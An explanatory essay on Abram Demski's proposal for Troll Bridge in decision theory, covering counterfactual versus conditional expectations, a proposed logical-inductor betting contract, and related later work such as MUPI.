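Demski accepts both his Dutch book argument, which suggests that counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, and Troll Bridge, which suggests that an agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he combines them by proposing that the two expectations should agree in reality but may differ inside a hypothetical.

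His simplest example is an agent that happens to have the same expectations of both kinds, +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. When it considers the troll's argument, it has to suppose that B is provable. Within that supposition, its conditional expectation for crossing falls, but its counterfactual expectation needn't:

| | Conditional expectation of crossing | Counterfactual expectation of crossing |
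|---|---|---|
| In reality | +10 | +10 |
| Supposing that B is provable | −10 | +10 |

The agent chooses by the right-hand column, so even within the supposition it crosses for a good reason and gets +10, and the argument for B fails. Without a proof of B, nothing lowers the conditional expectation in reality, so the top row stays as it is. The bookie in Demski's Dutch book therefore has no gap between the agent's real expectations to exploit.

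The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent's two expectations differ. Demski says this would punish anyone who didn't decide like an evidentialist. Since evidentialists don't cross, nobody could cross safely, and the problem would no longer show that one way of reasoning is better than another.

A commenter raised the more worrying possibility that an agent's method for working out counterfactuals might itself resemble logic. The troll could then blow up the bridge when that method is inconsistent, instead of when PA is, and the original argument would work with the method in place of PA. Demski replied that his counterfactuals would obey too few logical rules for the argument to get started. But he agreed that the concern was serious, since an agent might still come to trust a system like PA strongly enough to become vulnerable again.

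### Bets that don't respond to proofs

The proposal needs something that makes the two expectations agree, because otherwise their agreement would be a coincidence. Demski wants them to converge as the agent gains experience, and one of his ideas is to change how conditional bets work in a logical inductor.

The usual conditional price comes from combining ordinary shares, so a proof that crossing leads to an explosion pushes the price of "safe" given "I cross" down to zero. Demski proposes a contract whose parts traders can't buy or sell separately. It pays out only if the agent crosses, and otherwise the seller refunds the buyer. A trader who bets on an explosion because of a proof therefore profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If the agent never crosses and blows up the bridge, the price of "safe" can stay high despite the proof.

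This means rejecting the ratio formula even where the probability of crossing is above zero. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition, but Demski knows of none who reject it in such cases. He admits that his contract sounds like "a huge hack". The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but Demski thinks the rule would now be harmless, because an agent that crossed might have done so because of the contract's price.

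Experience alone won't lead every agent to cross, because one that starts out certain of an explosion never tries, and so never finds out that it was wrong. Demski expects a patient agent that isn't worried about irreversible disasters to try the bridge occasionally, because the information would be valuable. But he told the same commenter that he was only making the definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing. He had no principle under which staying would be irrational.

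### After 2021

When Demski published the proposal in April 2021, he wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out". Nobody seems to have published a full construction by 2026, though one could exist under another name. A reader of his post later said they had a theory of logical counterfactuals under which the agent crosses the bridge, but they hadn't fully formalised it and had no account of how an agent would learn. In January 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude’s Constitutional Structure* included Demski's remark in a list of signs that the problem was still unsolved, but the list is weak evidence because it came from a literature review by an AI model.

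Demski had also asked whether agents using his theory would want to keep it if they could rewrite themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) asks more generally when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem had been an obstacle for earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions acceptable. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, including several updateless ones.

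The same commenter mentioned a newer model called MUPI, which tries to avoid logical counterfactuals. A MUPI agent treats the whole universe, including itself, as a program, and is uncertain which program it is. When it considers an action, it updates its beliefs as though it had learned it would take that action, so its expectations about similar agents change too. This is essentially evidentialism with a different account of where the probabilities come from. If such an agent also accepted proofs about its own behaviour, it would presumably have trouble with Troll Bridge too.
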